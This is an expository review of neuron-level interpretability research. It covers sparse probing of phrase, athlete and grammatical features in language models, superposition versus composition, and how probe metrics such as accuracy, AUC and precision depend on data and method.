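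- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another, although the model has to recognise the same name each time.
- When the team measured how much of the "both tokens present" signal came from neurons that computed it themselves and passed it straight to the output, the median share was about 23%.

The team called this simple version "clearly false". Looking up an athlete's sport is harder than noticing that "security" follows "social", so the three-neuron sum may still be a fair description of phrase detection. The sum shows that the information can be read from those three neurons, but not that later layers read it by adding them up.

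### Why phrases can share neurons cheaply

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share neurons. In the first, feature B is present and A is absent, and the readout for A has to stay off despite a little activation from B. A threshold handles this well. In the second, A and B are both present and the model has to represent both at their correct strengths, which is much harder with a ReLU or GELU. Two-word phrases avoid the second kind because only one pair of words can end at a given token.

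A phrase such as "social security" is also either present or absent, so a weak activation never has to represent a partial match. Two tokens are enough to identify the phrase, which leaves a wide gap between the lowest activation with the phrase and the highest without it. The boundary is much less clear for the language of a text, because the evidence is graded.

A construction in the same paper shows how far exclusivity can go. Place n features at equal spacing around a circle of radius α, so that feature i is a point at angle 2πi/n. To read feature j when only feature i is present, take the dot product of the two points, add a bias b, and apply ReLU:

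output j = ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b).

Setting b = −α² cos(2π/n) makes the output for the two nearest neighbours exactly 0, and ReLU removes the negative values for points further away. Setting α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) makes the correct output exactly 1. Two numbers can therefore store any number of features without error, as long as exactly one is present at a time.

This works only if the features are mutually exclusive. If features 1 and 3 of the five on the circle are both present, their outputs are both 0, and the output for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.45.

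Packing more features onto the circle requires larger weights and a more negative bias. For five features, α is 1.2 and b is −0.45, while for a hundred, α is 22.5 and b is about −506. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that layers with a lot of superposition should show the same pattern, so they multiplied the bias by the size of the input weights for every neuron in all seven Pythia models. The early layers stood out for their large weights and strongly negative biases. Based on this and results from toy models, the team suggested that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

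This is the weakest of the paper's arguments about phrases. The construction gives every feature its own output neuron, so strictly speaking it describes storage in the residual stream rather than neurons that share features. The team acknowledges this and adds that something other than superposition could produce the same weights. Still, the team also found the phrase neurons in the early layers, so the two observations are at least consistent.

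### What rarity does to the score

One in five snippets in the probing data ends with the target phrase, which is far rarer in ordinary text. This difference in frequency alone can determine whether a neuron looks dedicated to the phrase.

A neuron that fires on every instance of a phrase and on 5% of everything else has an accuracy of 97.5% on balanced data, because it classifies all of the positives and 95% of the negatives correctly. But if the phrase makes up only one token in 10,000, the neuron fires about 500 times on something else for each time it fires on the phrase, so its precision is about 0.2%.

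A linear probe can require two neurons to fire by adding their activations and setting a high threshold. If the second neuron has the same error rate as the first and their errors are independent, both fire by mistake on 0.25% of other tokens, or 25 in 10,000, and precision rises to 4%. Adding another such neuron lowers the expected number of false alarms to 1.25 and raises precision to 44%.

One in 10,000 is a high frequency for a phrase. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested phrases that occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text, a minimum frequency of about one in 333,000.

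| Neurons that must all fire | Accuracy on balanced data | Precision if the phrase is 1 token in 10,000 | Precision if it is 1 in 333,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.2% | 0.006% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 44% | 2% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 94% | 32% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99.7% | 91% |

The same neurons produce different curves on balanced data and ordinary text. On balanced data, accuracy is nearly flat from k = 1, as it would be for a dedicated neuron. On ordinary text, F1 for the more common phrase rises from 0.004 at k = 1 to 0.07, 0.62 and 0.97 as neurons are added, which looks like a distributed code.

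The improvement depends heavily on the neurons making their mistakes independently. If each added neuron fires by mistake on 20% of the tokens where the others all did, instead of 5%, then precision for the phrase that occurs once in 10,000 tokens is 1% with two neurons and 5% with three. Neurons that respond to the same topics, or to the same second word, could easily overlap this much.

There was a hint of the problem in the original scores, where all of the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision, even on the probing data. Neurons that respond to several phrases would show this pattern, but so would neurons for some broader feature. The training procedure probably contributed too, because it gave the rarer positive class extra weight, which pushes a probe towards positive predictions.

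### Neurons against random mixtures

Polysemantic neurons whose sum isolates a phrase don't by themselves prove superposition, because a rotated code with no more features than neurons would look similar. Gurnee and colleagues base their case for superposition on two claims. The first, which they support with the counting argument, is that there are more features than neurons. The second is that the neuron axes matter to the model's computation. If the axes do matter, something must push features off them, and a shortage of neurons would do that.

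They tested the second claim in the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. First, they trained a one-neuron probe on each of the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between a phrase and its negatives, and kept the 50 best F1 scores. They then multiplied the activations by a random square matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons, and repeated the procedure on the mixtures. The individual neurons scored higher than the mixtures, whose results were averaged over five random matrices.

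The gap probably understates how well features line up with neurons. The negatives all share a word with the phrase, but they don't include the unrelated phrases that also activate these neurons. Context also helps the mixtures, since a snippet that ends in "social security" is likely to be about government or pensions, and a random mixture can pick up some of that context. Later work also suggests that the neuron axes are meaningful. For example, Arora and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

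Usually between one and five neurons scored clearly higher than the rest, but all of the top 50 did well. According to the team, later layers need more than a bare distinction between the phrase and other text. They also need a comfortable margin between the weakest signal when the phrase is present and the strongest when it is absent, so the model may use more neurons for a phrase than a classifier needs.

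F1 can't measure this margin because it counts each answer only as right or wrong. The team therefore also plotted log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. A correct answer with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.105, and one with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.010, so log loss can keep falling long after F1 has stopped rising.

As k increased, log loss at first fell as a power of k, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. The line then bent sharply, and adding more neurons brought no improvement. The team suggested that this bend might indicate how many neurons the model uses for the phrase.

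The break point may not show how many neurons encode the phrase, because the curves for random mixtures also fell as a power of k and then hit a break point. A random mixture involves every neuron in the layer, so a break there can't mark the number of neurons in the phrase's code. It might instead reflect the limited training data (at most 10,000 snippets per phrase) or errors that all the coordinates share. One test would be to repeat the measurement with several times as many snippets. If the break moved to a larger k, it would reflect the probe more than the model. The lower loss of the neuron probes is firmer evidence, and it agrees with the F1 comparison.

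### 1,500 phrases in newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the phrase experiment at a much larger scale. From a billion tokens of web text, they chose the 1,500 phrases whose words were most strongly associated, occurring together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For each phrase, they used 1,600 positive snippets and 1,600 negative snippets that shared one of its words. They trained probes on the first six layers of several recent models.

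They compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder approximates the output of one MLP layer, the part of a transformer that contains the neurons. It takes the layer's input, activates a few features from a large learned dictionary, and adds up one output vector for each active feature. The transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B has 262,000 features per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons in the MLP layer itself.

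The paper reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons but doesn't give the k for this figure, and the results for individual layers suggest it may not be the score of a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, one neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89 depending on the layer, and eight neurons averaged between 0.98 and 0.99. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, one neuron averaged about 0.95 and eight about 0.99. Choosing the best layer separately for each phrase would raise the single-neuron averages, though perhaps not to 0.988. Even without that increase, they are high for one neuron out of thousands.

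Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked what the chosen neurons respond to. For each phrase, they took the neuron with the best score across the six layers and found the passage of web text that activated it most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the target phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the best transcoder feature.

The high AUC and the near-zero match rate are compatible because AUC doesn't depend on how common the phrase is. The imaginary neuron that fires on every instance of the phrase and on 5% of other text has an AUC of 0.975 even when the phrase is so rare that almost all of the neuron's firings are mistakes.

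The match test is harsh, though, because it uses only the passage that activates each neuron most strongly. Each of the "social security" neurons would probably fail it, since they respond more strongly to other inputs. A neuron that fails may still help encode the phrase. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate for neurons was 0.6%. If every neuron responded equally strongly to m different things, the target would come first about once in m tries, so 0.6% would correspond to roughly 170 things per neuron. Real triggers vary in strength, so this is only a rough estimate of how much sharing there might be.

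AUC is also a poor guide to what a transcoder feature responds to. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs on the phrases, but one matched the target in 21.7% of cases and the other, trained with a simpler objective, in 2.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the model itself represents the phrase features transcoders find. A transcoder with a feature for "social security" may have recovered something the model spreads over several neurons, or it may have learned a convenient summary that the model never uses. On a broader set of probing tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders, so the transcoders' advantage seems limited to narrow features such as phrases.

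The neurons of one model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, did much better on the match test. It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which splits each MLP layer into groups of neurons called experts and uses a router to activate only a few experts for each token. The best neurons in its routed experts matched the target phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for its other neurons, which presumably belong to the expert that processes every token. Each layer has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons in all, nearly nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. With that many neurons, a layer can give more phrases their own neuron.

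## Athletes and other composite features, where gains are gradual without superposition

In the phrase experiments, extra neurons help because each one also fires for other phrases. Extra neurons can also help without superposition, when the label combines several features. If a model has one neuron for baseball players, another for basketball players and so on, a probe for "athlete" needs all of them, even though each neuron represents only one feature. "Athlete" is then a composite feature, a union of simpler features. A composite feature can also be an intersection, such as "living female soccer player". Gurnee and colleagues warn that a poor score at k = 1 and a good one at larger k are as consistent with a composite feature as with superposition, and they list this among the weaknesses of sparse probing.

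### Curves from perfect neurons

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and each fires on every player of one sport and on nobody else. The five sports are equally common, and half of the test examples are athletes. A probe with one neuron correctly classifies 20% of the athletes and all of the non-athletes, so its accuracy is 60%. Each additional neuron identifies another fifth of the athletes, which raises accuracy by 10 percentage points.

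For the intersection, suppose that one neuron fires on living people, one on women and one on soccer players. Half of the examples are living female soccer players, and the other half are spread evenly over the seven remaining combinations. The soccer neuron fires on all of the positives and on three of the seven negative groups, which gives an accuracy of 79%. If the probe also requires the neuron for women to fire, it misclassifies only dead female soccer players, and accuracy rises to 93%. Requiring the third neuron as well excludes that group and brings accuracy to 100%.

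| k | Union of five sports: accuracy | Athletes missed | Intersection of three properties: accuracy | Negatives wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 79% | 43% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The union's curve is a straight line, whereas the curve for weak independent neurons with d = 1 bends (69%, 76%, 81%, 84%, 87%). This difference is little help in telling the two apart in practice, because real categories are rarely equal in size. If the five sports account for 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of athletes, and the probe takes them from most to least common, the union's curve also bends (75%, 85%, 92.5%, 97.5%, 100%).

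The accuracy curve for the intersection depends heavily on the choice of negative examples. If each negative lacks exactly one of the three properties, with equal numbers of each kind, accuracy is 67% with one neuron, 83% with two and 100% with three. If the negatives are people picked at random and only 2% of them play soccer, the soccer neuron alone reaches 99% and looks like a dedicated neuron for living female soccer players.

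### Sport, gender and living-person neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia 6.9B that could be the parts of both composites. They took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and searched the Pile for passages that mention those people by name. The sports dataset has 5,000 passages about players of American football, soccer, baseball, basketball and ice hockey. Each passage ends with the player's name, and no name appears more than three times, so a neuron that responds only to a few famous players can't score well. The probes use only the surname, because first names reveal too much, especially about gender.

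Single neurons distinguished the players of particular sports. Their average activations on each token in the vocabulary showed that they respond to almost anything connected with the sport, including its players' names. The exception was the "hockey" neuron, which seems to respond to Canada-related text in general. It probably scored well because the dataset contains only athletes, and ice hockey has the closest ties to Canada of the five sports.

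A probe for "athlete" built from these neurons would therefore not match the ideal union and would probably flag coaches and commentators too. The paper uses "athlete" to illustrate the problem and doesn't show that a probe for it improves as sport neurons are added one at a time.

The same model has individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. Gurnee and colleagues think it more natural for a model to combine these with a soccer neuron than to represent living female soccer players separately. A sparse probe would detect the combination only if all three neurons were in the same layer, but they expect that models also combine features across layers.

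Ablating the factual neurons one at a time barely affected the model's ability to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Perhaps earlier layers had already computed the fact and these neurons merely respond to it, or other neurons carry the same information.

Google DeepMind found a baseball neuron in Pythia 2.8B that did affect the model's predictions. The neuron separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.893. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Fixing it at zero lowered that probability to about 57%. The different measures may explain part of the contrast with Gurnee and colleagues' result. A drop from 85% to 75% raises the loss, but a test of classification accuracy would miss it because the model still gives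 the right answer.

The baseball neuron also falls short of the ideal. In news text it fired on baseball and, to some extent, on other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fired on the word "External" in the heading "External Links". The neurons in a real union may therefore well be polysemantic themselves.

### Which neurons fire together

We can distinguish a union from the kind of superposition seen in phrases by counting how many of the chosen neurons fire on each positive example. All three "social security" neurons fire on "social security", whereas only one of the sport neurons fires on a typical athlete. A few people should activate two, such as Michael Jordan, who played minor-league baseball as well as basketball.

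A count of one neuron shows that the label splits into parts, but not that each part has a dedicated neuron or that the researcher has named the parts correctly. For example, the Canada neuron would pass the test as a hockey neuron if few of the other athletes were Canadian.

Counting how many neurons fire can't distinguish an intersection from a feature in superposition, because all three neurons fire on every living female soccer player. The activations can even be identical in the two cases. Three neurons that are either on or off have eight possible patterns. In one model, these stand for the eight combinations of living, female and soccer player. In another, they stand for eight unrelated phrases. In both models, a probe for the input that turns on all three neurons scores 79% with one neuron, 93% with two and 100% with three. The models differ only in what else activates each neuron.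 In the first, the four groups that activate the second neuron are all women, while in the second, the four phrases that activate it have nothing in common.

The way to test an intersection is therefore to look at examples with only some of the properties. Google DeepMind's study of athletes' names has a measure that suits this, called the non-linear excess. For two properties A and B, it combines a neuron's average activation E in four groups:

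excess = E(A and B) − E(A only) − E(B only) + E(neither).

When A is "female" and B is "plays soccer", a neuron that fires for women has an excess of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. A neuron that needs both properties has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that fires equally for either or both has an excess of −1. The team applied the measure to first names and surnames, but it would work equally well here. An excess near 1 would mean that a neuron responds to the combination, as the phrase neurons do. An excess of 0 would suggest that it carries the parts separately, though not necessarily one part per neuron, since a neuron that outputs 1 for either property alone and 2 for both also has an excess of 0.

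### Misses and false alarms

A single neuron's errors can also suggest whether its feature is narrower or broader than the label. One sport neuron, used to detect athletes, has 100% precision and 20% recall because its feature is narrower than the label. One soccer neuron, used to detect living female soccer players, has 100% recall and 70% precision because its feature is broader.

Gurnee and colleagues give a grammatical example of each from Pythia 6.9B. One neuron, found by probing for passive verbs, has high recall and low precision. It fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions, such as "by" in "was written by", and on some past participles that modify nouns, such as "written" in "a letter written in haste". Another, found by probing for verbs in general, has high precision and low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or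 several other forms. The two neurons nearly complement each other, so "verb" may be partly a union of the features they detect. But they are in neighbouring layers, so a probe that reads a single layer couldn't combine them.

Low recall with high precision is more informative than high recall with low precision, which could mean either one broad feature or several unrelated ones. Someone has to read the false alarms to tell which. The passive-verb neuron's false alarms are grammatically close to passive verbs, which suggests one broad feature, whereas the "prime factors" neuron also fires on "International Coven", which seems unrelated. Many cases will be harder to judge, because nobody has an objective test for shared meaning, as Gurnee and colleagues admit. They would not call a neuron polysemantic if it fired on knives, forks and spoons, since these share a meaning.

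Measured precision also depends on which negatives the dataset contains. A neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to lower the score. Similarly, a probe for politicians can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general if the negatives are other people's names, or from one for people if the negatives are random words.

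### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the long-standing term "distributed representation" covers two different strategies, superposition and composition. In composition, a model represents an object by combining independent features, such as a colour and a shape. Olah uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who compared several ways for on/off neurons to represent coloured shapes.

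Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects. A local code gives each object its own neuron. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. A dense code has only four neurons and gives each object a different pattern of on and off. The table shows how accurate probes would be if half of the examples had the feature and the rest were spread evenly over the other objects.

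| Code | Neurons | Accuracy for "red" as k grows | Accuracy for "red square" as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 63%, 75%, 88%, 100% | 100% |
| Compositional | 8 | 100% | 90%, 100% |
| Dense | 4 | depends on which patterns stand for red objects | 77%, 90%, 97%, 100% |

In the local code, probe accuracy for "red" rises gradually as neurons are added, even though the code has no superposition. The probe eventually detects red perfectly, but Olah doesn't think such a code has a "red" feature, because its features are the 16 coloured shapes. In the compositional code, conversely, a probe for "red square" succeeds although the code represents only colours and shapes. In both codes, the number of neurons the probe needs depends on how well the label matches the features the network uses.

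Olah also argues that the two strategies compete. A layer of m on/off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different pattern for each of the 2^n combinations, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, the layer can represent 2^m features. Four neurons can therefore represent up to four features in the first case and 16 in the second.

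The earlier construction, which places mutually exclusive features around a circle, shows the same conflict when activations are continuous. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three features on such a circle cancel out when they are equally active, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

A code can mix composition and superposition when combinations are rare or limited. In another of Thorpe's codes, the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. For example, neurons A and B together represent "green", and D and E together represent "square". Colour and shape still combine, but no single neuron represents a particular colour or shape, so evidence of composition doesn't rule out superposition among the parts.

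By this argument, gender, being alive and playing soccer should be poor candidates for sharing neurons, because they can occur in almost any combination. Sports are better candidates, since most athletes play only one professionally. So although co-firing can identify a union fairly easily, the parts of a union are also the features that could share neurons with the least interference.

### Later attempts to measure the difference

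*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) scores superposition between pairs of features, such as "red" and "square", in a model that processes images and text. The score is the sum, over 1,000 selective neurons, of the share of each neuron's response that goes to the two features. A neuron that responds only to red adds 1 to the score, and so does a neuron that responds equally to red and square and to nothing else. The score therefore can't distinguish two neurons that each respond to one of the features from two that each respond to both.

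Counting dimensions works better, at least when the researchers know the parts in advance. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking one process takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes 10, while tracking every joint state takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, whereas the joint code would have needed 135. The result also held in a model with 480 dimensions, which had room for the full joint code.

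Shai and colleagues then varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. Each process moved the activations in its own directions, which were nearly perpendicular to those of the others. This is good evidence of composition, but it comes from the residual stream, where the axes have no special meaning. It doesn't show whether each process would have its own neurons, so probe accuracy for one process could still rise slowly as neurons are added.

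Two other studies look for composition among the learned features of sparse autoencoders. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found no single learned feature for tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter; the best match was the overlap of two features (*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, 2026). *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) removes learned features separately and together, and checks whether their separate effects on the model's output add up to the joint effect.

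## Grammatical categories, which range from a few neurons to many

Researchers studying grammar were the first to routinely measure how many neurons a feature needs. Between 2018 and 2022, several teams trained classifiers to label words as nouns, plurals or past-tense verbs, and measured how concentrated the information was by the number of neurons the classifiers needed. They studied translation networks, ELMo, BERT, XLNet and fastText, which are all much smaller than current language models and now mainly of historical interest.

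These teams also used "neuron" more loosely, to mean any one number in a model's representation of a word, even when that number was the output of a whole transformer block. Such numbers don't come directly from an elementwise nonlinearity, so there is little reason to expect features to align with them, and "dimension" is a better name.

### The smallest set that matches the full probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied small translation and language models built from LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. LSTM outputs pass through an elementwise nonlinearity, so it is fair to call them neurons here. A linear probe on all the translation model's neurons identified the part of speech of English words with 93.5% accuracy. A new probe trained on only the top 10% of them reached 89.1%.

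Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, turned this into a procedure for finding a minimal set:

1. Train a linear probe on every dimension of every layer at once.
2. Rank the dimensions by the size of their weights, taking the strongest few for each label before moving on to weaker ones.
3. Train a new probe on the top-ranked dimensions only.
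4. Add another 1% of the dimensions and retrain, until accuracy is within half a percentage point of the full probe.

They applied it to four tasks. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word to one of about 45 classes. Semantic tagging labels words by meaning, such as location or event. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging labels each word by how it combines with its neighbours, and is almost as hard as parsing the sentence.

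| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Each set has to cover all of a task's labels. For part-of-speech tagging, 400 dimensions is about nine per label if no two labels share any. CCG supertagging has several hundred labels, which may be one reason it needs so many more dimensions. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since chunking has only about two dozen and still needs more dimensions than part-of-speech tagging. The set sizes are approximate. In BERT, each step adds about 100 dimensions, and widening the margin from half a point to two points shrinks the CCG set from 1,500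 to 698.

Comparing the top dimensions with random ones reveals more about how the information is distributed. Durrani and colleagues kept either the top fifth of the dimensions or a random fifth, set the rest to zero and tested the original probe without retraining it. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90% with the top fifth and 28% with a random fifth. For CCG supertags, it was 75% and 71%. If almost any fifth of the dimensions does nearly as well as the best fifth, the information must be widely spread and highly redundant. In ELMo, the gap for CCG was much larger, 68% against 41%.

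### Has the probe just learned the words?

A probe can score well on parts of speech by recognising individual words and memorising a label for each. To measure this, Durrani and colleagues used a control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. It gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The random labels are about as common as the real ones. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

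With all of BERT's dimensions, the part-of-speech probe scored 96.0% on the real labels and 81.6% on the random ones, a selectivity of 14.5 points. With the best 400 dimensions, it scored 95.9% and 64.2%, so selectivity rose to 31.7 points. The smaller probe does the real task almost as well and is much less able to memorise random labels, which is a good reason to keep the number of dimensions small.

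Still, 64% accuracy on random labels is high. The 400 dimensions evidently identify many individual words, and a word's identity is often enough to predict its tag. In the English data of Dalvi and colleagues, giving each word its most frequent tag was right 91.6% of the time, less than two points below their probe on the full translation model. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the dimensions encode a grammatical category independently of individual words. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) used a stricter safeguard, dividing the data so that no word appeared, in any of its forms, in both the training and test sets.

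The full probe can also be a poor standard of comparison. *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models* (Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) used 260 labels and only about 5,000 sentences for tagging Palestinian Arabic. AraBERT's accuracy was 82.2% with 20% of the dimensions and 78.8% with all of them. The full probe had overfitted, so requiring a smaller probe only to come close to its accuracy was too lenient a test.

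### Many neurons, or many kinds of word?

All three teams found that closed word classes, which rarely gain new members, needed few neurons, while open classes needed many. In Dalvi and colleagues' translation models, question adverbs such as "when" and "where" needed fewer than ten neurons, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. Durrani and colleagues found that interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons and plural proper nouns needed many. Abdelali and colleagues found that in Arabic, personal pronouns needed few and past-tense verbs needed many.

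The class "to" contains a single word, so a neuron that detects this word detects the whole class, whereas nouns include months, cities, animals and abstractions, and a model may have separate neurons for each. Dalvi and colleagues found one neuron that responded most strongly to the names of nine months (and to "presidential"), and another that responded most strongly to numbers. A probe for nouns that collects such neurons would improve gradually for the same reason as a probe for athletes. This may be why open classes are usually described as "distributed".

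Some evidence points to a distributed code. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained the English part-of-speech probe on the lowest-ranked 10% of the translation model's neurons, it still reached 80.6%. It should have done worse if the information were confined to a few top-ranked neurons. With the bottom 10% of their language model's neurons, accuracy was only 62.4%, so how widely the information is distributed may depend on what the network was trained to do.

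The counting method can also make a class look more distributed than it is. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that together made up 25% of the absolute weight for a label. During training, they penalised both the absolute values of the weights and their squares. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The absolute values sum to 1 whether the probe uses one neuron or splits the weight equally, but splitting it reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The penalty therefore favours using both copies, and the count includes neurons that add no information. Dalvi and colleagues chose this penalty because they wanted to find groups of related neurons, not just one member of each.

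Different labels can also share neurons, so their counts are not independent. In the Arabic model QARiB, Abdelali and colleagues found that about 54% of the top neurons for determiners and nouns overlapped. Arabic attaches the word for "the" to the noun, so one written word often contains both a determiner and a noun.

Either the variety of nouns or a distributed code could explain their high neuron counts. Checking how many of the chosen neurons fire on a typical noun would help distinguish between these explanations, as it does for athletes.

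Stańczak and colleagues found the 50 most informative dimensions for each of 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages, and counted how many of the 50 each pair of languages shared. The average overlap was about 20%, whereas two random sets of 50 from BERT's 768 dimensions would share about three, or 7%. In multilingual BERT, 40% of language pairs overlapped significantly for number (singular or plural) but only 10% for case, which can have many more values. Overlap was generally lower for categories with more possible values, although number and person were exceptions.

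### Information curves in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, chose dimensions by how well they work together, instead of by their weights in a full probe. Their greedy method finds the best single dimension, then the best one to add to it, and so on up to 50. With an ordinary probe, this would mean training about 38,000 classifiers for each property in BERT.

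They modelled the representations as Gaussian so that they would not have to train a separate probe for every subset of dimensions. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, they estimated the mean of each dimension and the covariance of each pair. They could then get the Gaussian for any subset by deleting the other dimensions from the mean vector and the covariance matrix.

On the vertical axis they plotted mutual information, which measures how much the chosen dimensions reduce uncertainty about the property:

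information = H(V) − H(V | chosen dimensions).

H(V) is the uncertainty about the property's value V before seeing the dimensions, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the result by H(V) gives a score where 0 means no information and 1 means complete certainty. For Latin, the score was roughly zero, and the probe's average accuracy of just over 65% was hardly better than always guessing the most common value.

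Averaged over properties and languages, two dimensions of fastText gave 0.306 of the possible information, about twice as much as two dimensions of BERT's final layer. With 50 dimensions, the difference shrank to 0.053. Roughly 10 dimensions were enough for a property in fastText, compared with about 35 in BERT.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than BERT does. But the gap is much smaller as a share of each model's dimensions, since 10 of fastText's 300 dimensions is 3.3% and 35 of BERT's 768 is 4.6%. FastText also gives each word a fixed vector built partly from its spelling, and many grammatical properties are visible in word endings. For the Indic languages, however, BERT was more concentrated, and with 50 dimensions it held more information than fastText about gender, number and animacy.

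### Why the estimated information falls

Adding a dimension can never reduce the true information, because an ideal probe could ignore it. Yet the team's estimates often fell after a certain number of dimensions. This happened because the team couldn't compute the remaining uncertainty directly and instead estimated it from the probe's average log loss on test data, which is at least as large as the true uncertainty. The resulting estimate of the information is a lower bound, which gets looser when the probe models a dimension badly.

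If a property has two equally common values, H(V) is 1 bit. A probe that assigns 90% probability to its answers and is right 90% of the time has a log loss of 0.47 bits, so the estimated information is 0.53 bits. Adding a dimension whose values don't follow a bell curve might raise that probability to 99% without changing the probe's answers. The loss would then rise to 0.68 bits and the estimate would drop to 0.32, although accuracy hasn't changed and no information has been lost. Overfitting has a similar effect.

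The team's main curves show the best estimate from any subset of the dimensions chosen so far, so they can't fall. This is legitimate for a lower bound, but it means that a flat stretch may reflect the limits of the Gaussian model, while the remaining dimensions still contain more information.

### Rankings, probes and the model itself

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed how much these curves depend on the method. They separated the ranking of neurons from the probe and tried different pairings on 156 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT. In about half, every best-first ranking did better than a random order and every worst-first ranking did worse, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with its neurons in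 worst-first order than the linear probe did with its own best-first ranking, and sometimes the reverse was true. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity once the sets of neurons were large enough, which suggests that it memorised more words.

Another experiment tested whether the model uses the top-ranked dimensions by changing their values and measuring whether the model's word predictions changed in the property concerned. The dimensions with the largest difference in average value between classes affected the predictions more than those chosen by either probe, even though they weren't the best for probing. The sets of dimensions partly overlapped.

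### About a hundred neurons for agreement

In 2026, Arora and colleagues started from the model's behaviour, studying how it chooses verb forms. English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice and found that about 100 were enough to control it. Fixing all but about 200 neurons at their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, while fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 neurons, but the counts of 100 and 200 treat the same neuron at different word positions as separate neurons.

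When the team used the outputs of the MLP layers as units, which have no elementwise nonlinearity after them, the sets had to be about 100 times larger. This difference is a good reason not to compare the 100 neurons directly with the 400 dimensions for parts of speech in BERT. The tasks also differ. The 400 dimensions were used to distinguish about 45 labels, while the 100 neurons were used to choose between two verb forms in sentences built from four templates.

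Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller set in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. Ten neurons act at the subject and respond to plurals. The head passes the signal on, and the other eight neurons adjust the choice of verb at the end of the phrase, some of them toward the wrong form.

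The model normally prefers the correct verb by about 32 to 1, on a geometric average. Fixing the 18 neurons and the head at their average values cut this to about 2 to 1. Giving them their values from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number made the model prefer the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. The set also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. The team says the set isn't the complete mechanism. They chose some of the neurons by hand, left out the first MLP layer and found a second head that carries some of the signal.

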